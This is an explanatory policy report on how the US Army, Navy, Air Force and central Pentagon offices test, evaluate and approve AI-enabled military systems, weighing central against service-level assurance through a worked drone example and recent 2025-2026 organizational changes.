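# Federated and Centralized Assurance of Military AI Across Service Branches

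## Who tests and approves military AI in the United States

Assurance means using evidence to build justified confidence that a system will perform acceptably and safely in its intended use. No single American body does this for military systems that contain artificial intelligence. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force test and approve most of their own equipment. Several Pentagon offices write rules for the services, oversee some of their tests and certify particular properties of their systems. Defense agencies outside the services also buy and test systems. The Pentagon calls all of these bodies "components" of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

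The division starts to matter when equipment from several components is used in one operation. Suppose the Army builds a small drone that recognizes armored vehicles in its own video. An Air Force radar directs the drone where to look, and Navy command software merges reports from the drone and the radar into a list of possible targets. The Army flew the drone over an Army range, the Air Force measured the radar's errors against Air Force requirements, and the Navy approved the command software after trials with Navy crews. The joint commander who uses all three has three approvals but may have no evidence about how the systems work together. This operation has at least two seams, which are points where systems, data or responsibilities pass between organizations with different assurance arrangements.

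The problem has three broad solutions. One authority above the services could assure all such systems. Each service could keep assuring its own, leaving commanders to deal with the differences between services. Or the services could test separately but with common methods.

### Testing, certification and risk acceptance

Testing and evaluation are separate activities, though officials usually name them together. Testing means running a system under chosen conditions, and evaluation means judging the results. Engineers verify a system by checking it against its written specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. A drone can meet a specification of 90 percent correct labels on a fixed set of images and still be useless to a unit in Norway because the specification did not cover snow.

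Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check specifications. The developer and the program office (the government team that manages the purchase of a system) do most of it. Operational testing, run by an organization independent of the program office, puts the system in the hands of typical military users under realistic conditions. The Air Force has traditionally treated the two as separate phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testers of aircraft concentrate on flight safety and compliance with the contract. Operational testers check whether ordinary crews can accomplish the mission, and if they can't, the aircraft goes back to the developmental phase. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also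 describes live-fire testing, in which government testers examine how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how lethal it is.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a system meets a stated requirement, such as fitness to fly. Risk acceptance is the decision by a named official to field a system despite known remaining risks. Certification does not replace that decision, because testers often find faults that a program cannot fix before fielding, and an official must accept the resulting risk.

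### Why learned components strain ordinary testing

Programmers write the logic of conventional software line by line, so a reviewer can find the rule that governs a given case. A drone's recognition model instead learns from patterns in training data, and no line of its code defines a tank. Training also involves chance, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that several training runs on the same data can yield different models. Evidence about one trained model therefore does not automatically hold for another, even when the same contractor built both from the same images.

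Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that might affect a drone's camera, such as light, dust, viewing angle and camouflage, produce 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations even if each has only five settings, and an enemy can add new conditions. Aircraft engineers also face many combinations, but they can measure a wing at two speeds and use aerodynamic theory to work out what happens in between. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental test office, explains that machine learning lacks such a theory. A small change in the input can cause a chaotic change in the output, so good results in two cases are weak evidence about the cases between them.

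If the drone makes no error in 300 independent trials, testers can say with about 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent, because a drone with a 1 percent error rate would complete 300 trials without an error only about 5 percent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049). This inference applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so 300 error-free trials in the Arizona desert do not establish the error rate in a Baltic forest. A system's operating conditions are the environment, targets, users, tactics and adversary actions for which testers have shown its performance. For a learned system, these conditions are as much a part of the test result as the score.

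The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It recommended continuously monitoring the model, collecting the cases in which it fails, retraining it, and testing the new version on both old and new conditions. This departs from the sequence in which a system passes developmental testing, then operational testing, and then goes to the troops more or less finished. It also affects design, because testers can retrieve a drone's failures only if the drone records its sensor data in a usable form, and someone must include that recorder in the requirements years earlier. Many commercial retraining tools are designed for a constant, fast data connection, which forward units often lack.

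In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told its members, "We are not classically trained to do this." The finding predates the manual on operational testing and two guidebooks on developmental testing, so it is a better guide to the services' starting point than to their current practice. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

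### Which organizations may decide what

The program office has the widest practical influence. Its manager hires the contractor and pays for much of the testing. Under the Department of Defense manual, the manager must also complete the required certifications and give operational testers access to training data and model specifications. The manager also writes the criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational testing. If a drone's contractor ships a new AI model every month, loose criteria let the program office field most updates on its own evidence.

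In mid-2026 the Pentagon changed where drone program offices sit in its organization by creating a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes this official the "single joint integrator" for all unmanned and autonomous programs, with power to direct their development, purchase and fielding. Collins (2026) reported that the role covers the smaller classes of drone, sea and ground vehicles, swarming software and counter-drone equipment. In August the Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own portfolio manager for robotic systems, who will work with the department-wide one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" and a target date of October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026),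 in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, though the department still needs legislation from Congress. These measures centralize the buying of drones but not necessarily their assurance, since Army testers can test a drone whoever directs its purchase.

Each service has an **operational test agency** that plans and runs operational tests and reports on them. An organization chart in *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, a 2024 briefing by Schmidt, then the Pentagon's operational test director, shows five: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Space Force's training and readiness command. These agencies are independent of program offices but belong to the same service as the programs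 they test, so a bad report from the Army's testers reflects badly on an Army program and goes up an Army chain of command.

**Safety and airworthiness authorities** also sit inside the military departments. Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command, for example, issue flight clearances for Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, and the Army and the Air Force have separate authorities. A Navy board reviews the safety of weapons and explosives. These bodies can delay a program in a way that a test report cannot, because an aircraft cannot fly without a clearance. But airworthiness engineers assess only whether a drone will stay in the air and away from people, so they can clear a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank.

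Above the services, the **developmental test office**, formally the Office of the Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, works under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The under secretary approves developmental test strategies for the largest programs, those whose main decisions stay with the Pentagon's acquisition chief. For other programs under developmental oversight, the under secretary only analyzes the evidence and advises whoever makes the decision. On AI, the office has so far worked through advice. It published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) added another guidebook on autonomous systems in September. On its web page, the office says that it has no formally approved AI policy yet and that service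 testers need one to have clear expectations. Pentagon policies require action, while guidance, as GAO notes, is generally optional.

The **central operational test office**, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has a firmer legal position. It writes policy for operational testing, monitors live-fire tests and must by statute approve the operational test plans of all major defense acquisition programs. It keeps a list of programs under its oversight and reports to the secretary and to Congress. The service agencies still run the tests, and acquisition officials decide whether to field a system, though an unfavorable report can make fielding politically difficult. Carroll Quade was performing the director's duties when the office published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By then the office had undergone staff cuts that, according to GAO's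 *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), reduced its capacity for oversight.

The **Joint Interoperability Test Command** (JITC) does the work most relevant to the example of the drone, the radar and the command software. It belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's shared networking (Shank, 2025, *DISA opens Joint Warfighter Test Center*). JITC's *Our Mission* describes the command as the department's only joint interoperability certifier and the only operational test agency outside the services for information technology and national security systems. Interoperability means that systems can exchange information and use it. A JITC certificate can therefore show that the drone's messages reach the Navy software in the right format, but not whether "tank" is the right word in the message.

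The existence of a joint test agency does not guarantee that a joint system will be tested as a whole. The services and US Cyber Command are assembling the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of cyber tools, from parts on different development schedules. In fiscal 2025, as in the previous year's report, DOT&E recorded no operational testing of the whole architecture. The parts had testers, but no agency led operational testing of the whole, and Cyber Command's response includes giving JITC that role.

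### The Pentagon's AI office and its changes of name

The remaining organization is the department's central AI office, which has moved twice and changed its name twice since 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes its history. The department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer in June 2018 and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor, the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

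The Congressional Research Service calls that move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general who first directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed the staff from administrative work, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A precedent supports Shanahan's view. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence." Congress then gave the unit's director a direct line to the secretary.

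Both men were talking about how fast the military adopts AI, but the move also affected assurance. It put the CDAO, which issues guidance on testing AI, under the same official as the developmental test office. That could make it easier to produce consistent advice, but the official's job also includes getting AI into service quickly. The central operational test office remains outside that official's chain of command.

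On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). The change followed a September executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Existing programs continue, and the new term does not change AI regulations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. By late November, the office's website named only two of its leaders, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the office's AI-enabled command software, so a service tester with a question about Maven may not know whom to ask.

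Under the 2024 manual, the CDAO leads the department's AI assurance strategy, issues testing guidance and best practices, and coordinates common test tools with the two central test offices. The manual does not give the CDAO power to approve or reject a service's system.

### Four functions that can each be central or local

To work out who assures military AI, it helps to split assurance into four functions and ask who performs each, because the organizations overlap too much for a useful answer about assurance as a whole.

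| Function | Central form | Service form |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A Pentagon office fixes requirements or test methods for every component | The service writes its own |
| Producing evidence | A joint agency runs the tests | The service's program office and test agency run them |
| Judging evidence | An office above the services decides whether the tests were adequate and what they show | The service's own evaluators decide |
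| Accepting the risk | A defense-wide official signs | A service official signs |

The Army's target-recognition drone passes through all four. First, someone must decide what performance is good enough. The usual measures are recall, the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are correct. Suppose Army officials require 85 percent recall and 90 percent precision, by day and at dusk, in temperate terrain. The central manual calls for metrics of this sort but leaves it to programs to tailor them, so the Army chooses the numbers within a centrally shaped standard. An Air Force office buying a similar drone could require 95 percent precision, or leave out dusk, and also comply with the manual.

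The contractor then scores the model on its own images, the program office flies the drone over a range, and the Army Test and Evaluation Command gives it to soldiers for a field exercise. The command also runs the model on images withheld from the developer, so that nobody could have tuned the model to them. The field exercise includes 200 armored vehicles. The drone labels 190 objects as armored vehicles and is right about 171 of them. Recall is 171 out of 200, or 85.5 percent, and precision is 171 out of 190, or 90 percent.

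After the drone meets the standard, evaluators still have to interpret the results. If 15 of its 19 false alarms were farm tractors at dusk, they could conclude that the drone meets its requirement, or that it works by day but should not fly near farms in the evening. Army evaluators give their assessment. If the drone is on the central operational test office's oversight list, that office gives a second assessment and may add that the exercise included too little testing at dusk to support any conclusion. If the program is too small for the list, the Army's assessment may be the only one. Certain autonomous weapons also need a separate senior review under DoD Directive 3000.09.

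Finally, an official signs to accept the risk. Under long-standing system-safety practice, greater risks require a more senior signer. A program manager may accept the lower levels of mishap risk, while the highest go to the service's acquisition executive. For the drone, an Army official might accept the risk of mistaking a tractor for a tank on condition that a soldier confirms every label after sunset. That condition then becomes part of the evidence. If the drone's reports flow into Navy command software that has no field for "unconfirmed, dusk," the Navy operator sees the label "tank" without knowing that nobody has confirmed it.

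When the contractor retrains the model on pictures of tractors, somebody must repeat the functions on a smaller scale. They must decide whether the old standard still fits, how much to retest, whether the new results are good enough and whether the soldier's confirmation is still necessary.

Setting the standard, producing the evidence, judging it and accepting the risk can each be done centrally or by the service. That allows sixteen arrangements, and American practice adds more by splitting several of these functions between the two. For a large program on the oversight list, the standard is partly central, the service produces the evidence, both levels judge it, and a service official usually accepts the risk. For a small program off the list, the service does almost all of this itself. A drone's interoperability certificate follows another pattern, in which a joint agency judges whether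 the drone's messages are fit for a joint network.

The three positions divide the four functions differently. Assurance by each service leaves all four with the service, or all but a small part of the first. Common methods with separate testing gives a central body part of the standard-setting but leaves testing and final approval with each service. Under central assurance, a central body could take over only the judging, much as the central operational test office already does for programs on its list. It could also take over the acceptance of risk, which would make an official outside the Army accountable for what an Army drone does.

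## The case for central assurance

An Army program office that has spent four years on a drone wants it to pass its tests. The Army's test command does too, to a lesser degree, because its officers depend on Army superiors for their next posts. Supporters of central assurance worry that these interests can bias testing even if no one cheats. Before soldiers use the drone, testers settle dozens of small questions, such as whether to fly in fog and whether the repeat of a failed run counts. A service that wants the system can honestly settle each one in its own favor. Supporters therefore argue that the Army may still run the tests, but someone who gains nothing from a good result should approve the plan beforehand and read the results afterward.

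Separate testing also produces numbers that look comparable but aren't. The Army's drone found 171 of 200 armored vehicles and raised 19 false alarms, for a precision of 90 percent. Suppose there were 380 other vehicles on the range, so that the drone mislabeled 5 percent of them. If the Air Force flies the same drone over a range with 200 armored vehicles and only 100 others, it should see about 5 false alarms, and precision would rise to 97 percent (171 of 176). Over farmland with 1,900 other vehicles, the drone would raise about 95 false alarms, and precision would fall to 64 percent (171 of 266). A joint commander choosing a 97 percent drone over a 90 percent one could mistake a difference between test ranges for a difference between drones. A central body could standardize the mix of vehicles or require every service to report the false-alarm rate alongside precision.

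People who can test a learned model are scarce, and the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI requires every program's test team to include experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and their data. Pooling these experts would let fewer of them cover the same work. Suppose five service test agencies each receive an average of four AI jobs a month, arriving at random. The standard deviation is then 2 (the square root of the average). To cope with a busy month, two standard deviations above the average, each agency needs staff for 8 jobs, or 40 across all five. A single pool would receive an average of 20 jobs a month, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and would need staff for only 29. The saving shrinks if all the services get busy at once, as they would in a war, or if an expert on sonar cannot judge a drone's camera.

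The joint commander has separate approvals for the drone, the radar and the command software, but no service answers for the combination. Supporters conclude that only a body above the services can. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet fill that gap. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners intend to confer with Congress on its powers by December 31 and to nominate a commander by January 7. None of the milestones Vincent listed concerns testing or approval.

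Most advocates support only part of the case for central assurance. In June 2026 Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the central operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports mandatory assessment of the department's AI models because "oversight can't be ad hoc." The think tank CNAS (2025) called for a single technical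 framework "across the Joint Force," but added that no single part of the acquisition or operational communities can make these systems safe alone.

Central standards also appeal to people who want the services to move faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also set a 120-day deadline for the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security. It calls for a shared AI test range as well, if Congress provides the money.

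### The central operational test office

Congress responded to the conflict of interest in 1983 by creating the central operational test office in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1984. Members of both parties believed that the services were buying weapons in quantity before independent testers had shown that the weapons worked in combat conditions, and that Congress was not getting an honest account of the results.

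Title 10 of the US Code keeps the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation apart from the officials who buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, because a director who had helped fix a system would later be judging work that was partly their own.

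Operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing. After testing, the director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The program cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until the congressional defense committees have that report. If the department puts the system into use sooner, the director must report on it as soon as practicable.

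The director can refuse a weak test plan and can hold up full production until a report is ready, but cannot veto the weapon. The secretary may still order production of a missile that the report says failed. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a briefing by the office's AI chief, describes the director as the secretary's "senior advisor" on operational and live-fire testing. The office's influence comes mostly from Congress, which reads the same report and controls the money.

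These powers suit missiles better than software. A missile program moves from small batches to full production once, and the law puts its checkpoint at that step. A contractor who retrains a drone's recognition model every month may make the drone much better or worse long after that point. The office has to rely on department policy to oversee such changes, and the secretary can rewrite that policy without asking Congress.

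### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The main policy of this kind for AI is DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers every component and every route by which the department buys systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as its parent, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the general rules for operational and live-fire testing. The manual appears to still be in force, with no known cancellation or replacement.

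Work starts with the program's master test plan. The program manager, the contractor and the testers prepare for it in a joint working group, which also helps choose the performance measures. The plan must start from an assessment of the mission's risks, which determines how much testing the system needs. It must include a "data card" that records where the data came from and who labeled them, and a "model card" that describes what the model can and cannot do. It must also explain how the testers will use simulation for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage, and how the program will monitor the system after fielding.

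The service's test agency then writes detailed plans for its own tests. These must identify conditions likely to push the system outside its expected limits and state how often the developer retrains the model and what retesting follows. The agency also advises the manager on the contract. This advice matters because a contractor who has not agreed to hand over training data and model parameters can later refuse, or charge for them.

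**Data.** The manual divides a program's data into four sets, according to who uses them and for what.

| Data set | Use | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model; nobody may use this set to judge operational performance | Developer, with access for testers |
| Validation | The developer checks learning and tunes the training settings | Developer, with access for testers |
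| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can do | Both |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | Testers only |

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It has to contain familiar cases, new ones and some faulty inputs. For the Army's drone, these could be desert tanks like those in the training images, tanks in snow, and frames garbled by a damaged sensor. The program manager and the test organizations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data, and the test organizations must withhold the data they need for independent testing. The independent set should also grow over time.

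Testers must examine the model inside the complete system and may also examine it alone. The manual tells them to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit on different hardware, which matters for a drone whose model was trained on large servers and then compressed to run on a small chip. Live-fire testers must attack the model as an enemy would, by poisoning its data, disguising targets so that it misses them, and extracting information from it.

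The service's test agency must find out whether operators can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its normal range of performance, and whether they notice unexpected behavior in time to react. It also measures their workload and checks the instructions. A recall figure of 85 percent does not measure whether a tired soldier at dusk can tell a low-confidence "tank" detection from a high-confidence one.

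The manager must set the criteria for new tests and plan for the model's upkeep after fielding. The test organizations must support monitoring to detect when incoming data drift away from the model's training data. They must also support ways to disengage a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version.

The services do nearly all of this work, and enforcement is only partly central. The central test office rules on exceptions for programs on its oversight list, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief enforces the manual for programs whose main decisions that official makes. For other programs, the head of the component enforces it. The Army therefore enforces the central standard on itself for a small drone that is not on the list, which leaves in place the conflict of interest that central assurance is meant to remove.

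### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Officials above the services can refuse permission for some autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The policy, which dates from 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," as the think tank CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

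Suppose the Army puts a warhead on its drone. If a soldier picks out one tank on a screen and the drone steers itself into that tank, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the soldier sends the drone into a valley to attack whatever tanks it finds, the weapon is autonomous, and the Army needs approval both before formal development and before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

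At the development stage, the three officials look mainly at design and plans. The drone must be able to keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. Its design and planned use must account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The Army needs a plan for realistic testing, a preliminary legal review and, if the drone uses AI, a plan to follow the department's ethical principles. Before fielding the drone, the Army must have carried out the tests, including tests against possible enemy actions, and shown that trained operators can understand the drone and switch its functions on and off. It also needs a finished legal review, a way to monitor changes in use and environment, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

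Approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. A change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review if it is so substantial that the old approval no longer covers the weapon. If a model changes every month, somebody has to decide every month whether the change is that substantial.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

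- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and engage only equipment such as incoming missiles;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

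Even exempt weapons must undergo the testing the directive requires. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles. It also does not cover the Army's original unarmed drone or the Navy's command software, although the labels they produce may lead to a strike. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Lawfare reported that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

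A service also makes the first judgment on whether its own weapon needs the review. It submits the weapons that require approval, and a working group from the central offices and the Joint Staff advises on doubtful cases when the service asks. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that programs document any exemption, which leaves a record for a later inquiry. But an Army office that believes in good faith that its drone is semi-autonomous may never raise the question with anyone outside the Army.

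Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. But advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it helped developers, because it added a flowchart and the working group without imposing major new limits on these weapons.

The White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year. As of early December, the January 2023 text still seems to be the latest public edition. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law, which would stop a future secretary from dropping it by memo.

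#### The dispute over definitions

Much of the argument about the update concerns the border between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, since the senior review usually depends on it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, objects that nobody knows how tightly an operator must bound a "specific target group." The directive's glossary partly answers this. A particular formation of tanks counts as a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. The glossary does not resolve the article's best example, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that hunt for single tanks nearby are still engaging the group that the operator selected.

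Intended use also complicates classification. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The same hardware can thus be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on software settings and orders. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, but this safeguard works only if they know what the exemption covers.

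CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers could then examine the drone, the radar and the command software together, even if none of them selects and attacks a target alone. The proposal appeals to supporters of central assurance because the danger may lie in the combination. It would also make the review much larger, since each new sensor or software update in the chain might count as a change to the weapon.

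"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no settled meaning. The US government said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The Senate committee's draft would keep the phrase and add features that a tester can check, including a way to intervene or end an attack, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

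### The AI model assessment team

Congress added another central body in section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The idea came from the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill (Maher, 2025, *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*). The section orders the secretary to set up a cross-functional team, a temporary group drawn from several offices, under the head of the CDAO. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the team's main product as a department-wide framework for assessing the AI that the Pentagon develops and buys. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and a check of compliance with ethical principles.

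AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a secondary source, gives June 2026 as the deadline for the team and June 2027 for the framework. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, adds that the department must name officials to lead on particular uses of AI and must assess its major AI systems by 2028. A briefing to Congress follows, and the team ends by 2030.

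It is unclear whether the team was running by its June deadline. The CDAO's rebranding in November cannot have made the work easier. The services may have to wait until mid-2027 for the framework.

The team could give the services comparable tests, which the central test office's manual does not quite do. The team is less convincing as a safeguard against self-interest, because it is temporary and its leader runs an office that also promotes the use of AI, while the test director's independence rests on a permanent statute and direct access to the secretary. A single assessment by 2028 is also poorly suited to models that may change several times in the following year.

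The fiscal 2027 bills so far contain no direct successor. A House Armed Services subcommittee text has sections titled "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" and "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework." The first resembles the Senate's plan for an incident repository. Both would help the center learn about failures after fielding, but collecting those reports is different from judging the evidence before fielding.

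### Can a central rule guide a test?

A Navy engineer planning trials of an underwater mine-hunting drone may find little help in the 2024 manual, which also covers Army drones and Air Force radars. The manual sets no performance thresholds. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, without indicating how much difference is enough. Critics of central assurance infer that any rule broad enough for every system will be too general to guide a test of one, so each service can comply without changing what it does.

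Part of the reply is that the manual was never meant to do this alone. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center on software and cybersecurity, explained in a webinar that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives engineers more specific advice than the manual does. It covers runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor intervenes when the main software departs from expected behavior, and cognitive instrumentation, which records the machine's internal steps so that testers can see why it acted as it did. But guidebooks are optional, so a service may ignore this advice.

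Rules about procedure hold up better. Requiring testers to keep some data from the developer, or to report how many harmless objects were on the range, takes no knowledge of mines or tanks. A service can break such a rule but can't easily comply in name only. The same rule would have exposed the difference between the 97 percent and the 64 percent drone.

The best reply is that central assurance relies more on reviewers' judgment than on rules. The central test director doesn't need a regulation that mentions fog, because the director's staff can read a drone's test plan, notice that every flight takes place in clear weather, and withhold approval. The 1983 law provides for such specific judgments, which require experienced reviewers. The Senate committee's draft would give the central office more to judge, but the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request for the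 same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer reviewers, the military will field more systems on general rules alone, as it already does with small, cheap drones that aren't on the oversight list.

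## The case for assurance by each service

Supporters of assurance by each service argue that the services know their own operating conditions best. A Navy engineer working on a mine-hunting drone, for example, can learn much from colleagues that a general manual leaves out. They know that a muddy seabed hides mines that would stand out on sand, and that in summer, warm water lying over cold bends a sonar beam. Test results for a learned system hold only for the conditions tested, so their value depends largely on who chooses those conditions. Supporters want that person to have experience operating in them. DOT&E, the central operational test office, accepts at least the premise that test conditions matter, and has called realistic operational conditions "the cornerstone of defensible T&E."

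Experienced operators can contribute to AI testing, as shown by an AI program that flew dogfights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a veteran test pilot aboard who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin of CNAS, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the novel maneuvers that had excited people in the simulator made the pilots end the test.

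The services also own most of what testing requires. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies about 90 aircraft on more than 7,400 missions a year, and the National Academies counted over 1,900 of those as test missions. The services employ the crews and keep the accident records too. A central authority would have to borrow all this or pay for its own. It would also face a long queue of varied systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that February. Wallin fears that lumping such systems into one process will slow them all down, because personnel software needs different tests from a weapon.

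Supporters argue that a service can judge its own equipment fairly, despite the charge of bias, because it bears the consequences of its mistakes. If an Army drone fails in combat, Army soldiers die, and the Army official who accepted the risk has to explain why. People will blame a central reviewer for approving a bad drone, but hardly anyone will trace a lost battle to a good drone that arrived a year late. An official who answers for both mistakes has a reason to weigh them against each other. This argument is strong when the harm stays inside the service. It is much weaker when the harm falls on a Navy crew that acts on a false label from an Army drone, or on civilians near the target, because the Army official may never have to answer to either.

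The last argument is that the military can learn more when each service chooses its own approach. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a model that changes every month. Suppose that any one approach has a 30 percent chance of working well. A central authority that picks one approach for everybody has that same chance of success, but if five services pick independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Services that chose badly gain nothing unless someone compares the results and they change course. The choices are also not independent if the services hire the same contractor and read the same guidebook.

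The Army has begun parallel experiments in how to fight with autonomous systems, according to Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026). Scanlon's *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an October 1 memo ordered a new Army command for futures and autonomous systems. The command will be the Army's part of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers's *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (2026). Experiments like these can show what soldiers can do with a drone, but someone still has to judge whether it is safe to field.

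### Shanahan's praise and its limits

Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, praised the services' test and evaluation (T&E) at the launch of the CNAS report in 2025. "There's nobody better in the world at T&E than our military services," he said. But he added that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other software that needs continuous updates.

The two remarks are consistent because Shanahan was praising the services' record with hardware and with software built in what he called a "very linear process." The Air Force used to upgrade its battle management software in blocks every couple of years, and each block went through developmental tests, operational tests and a staged fielding. AI updates may arrive "in hours and days," and a frequently retrained model does not stay unchanged long enough for the full tests that the services learned to run on more stable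 products.

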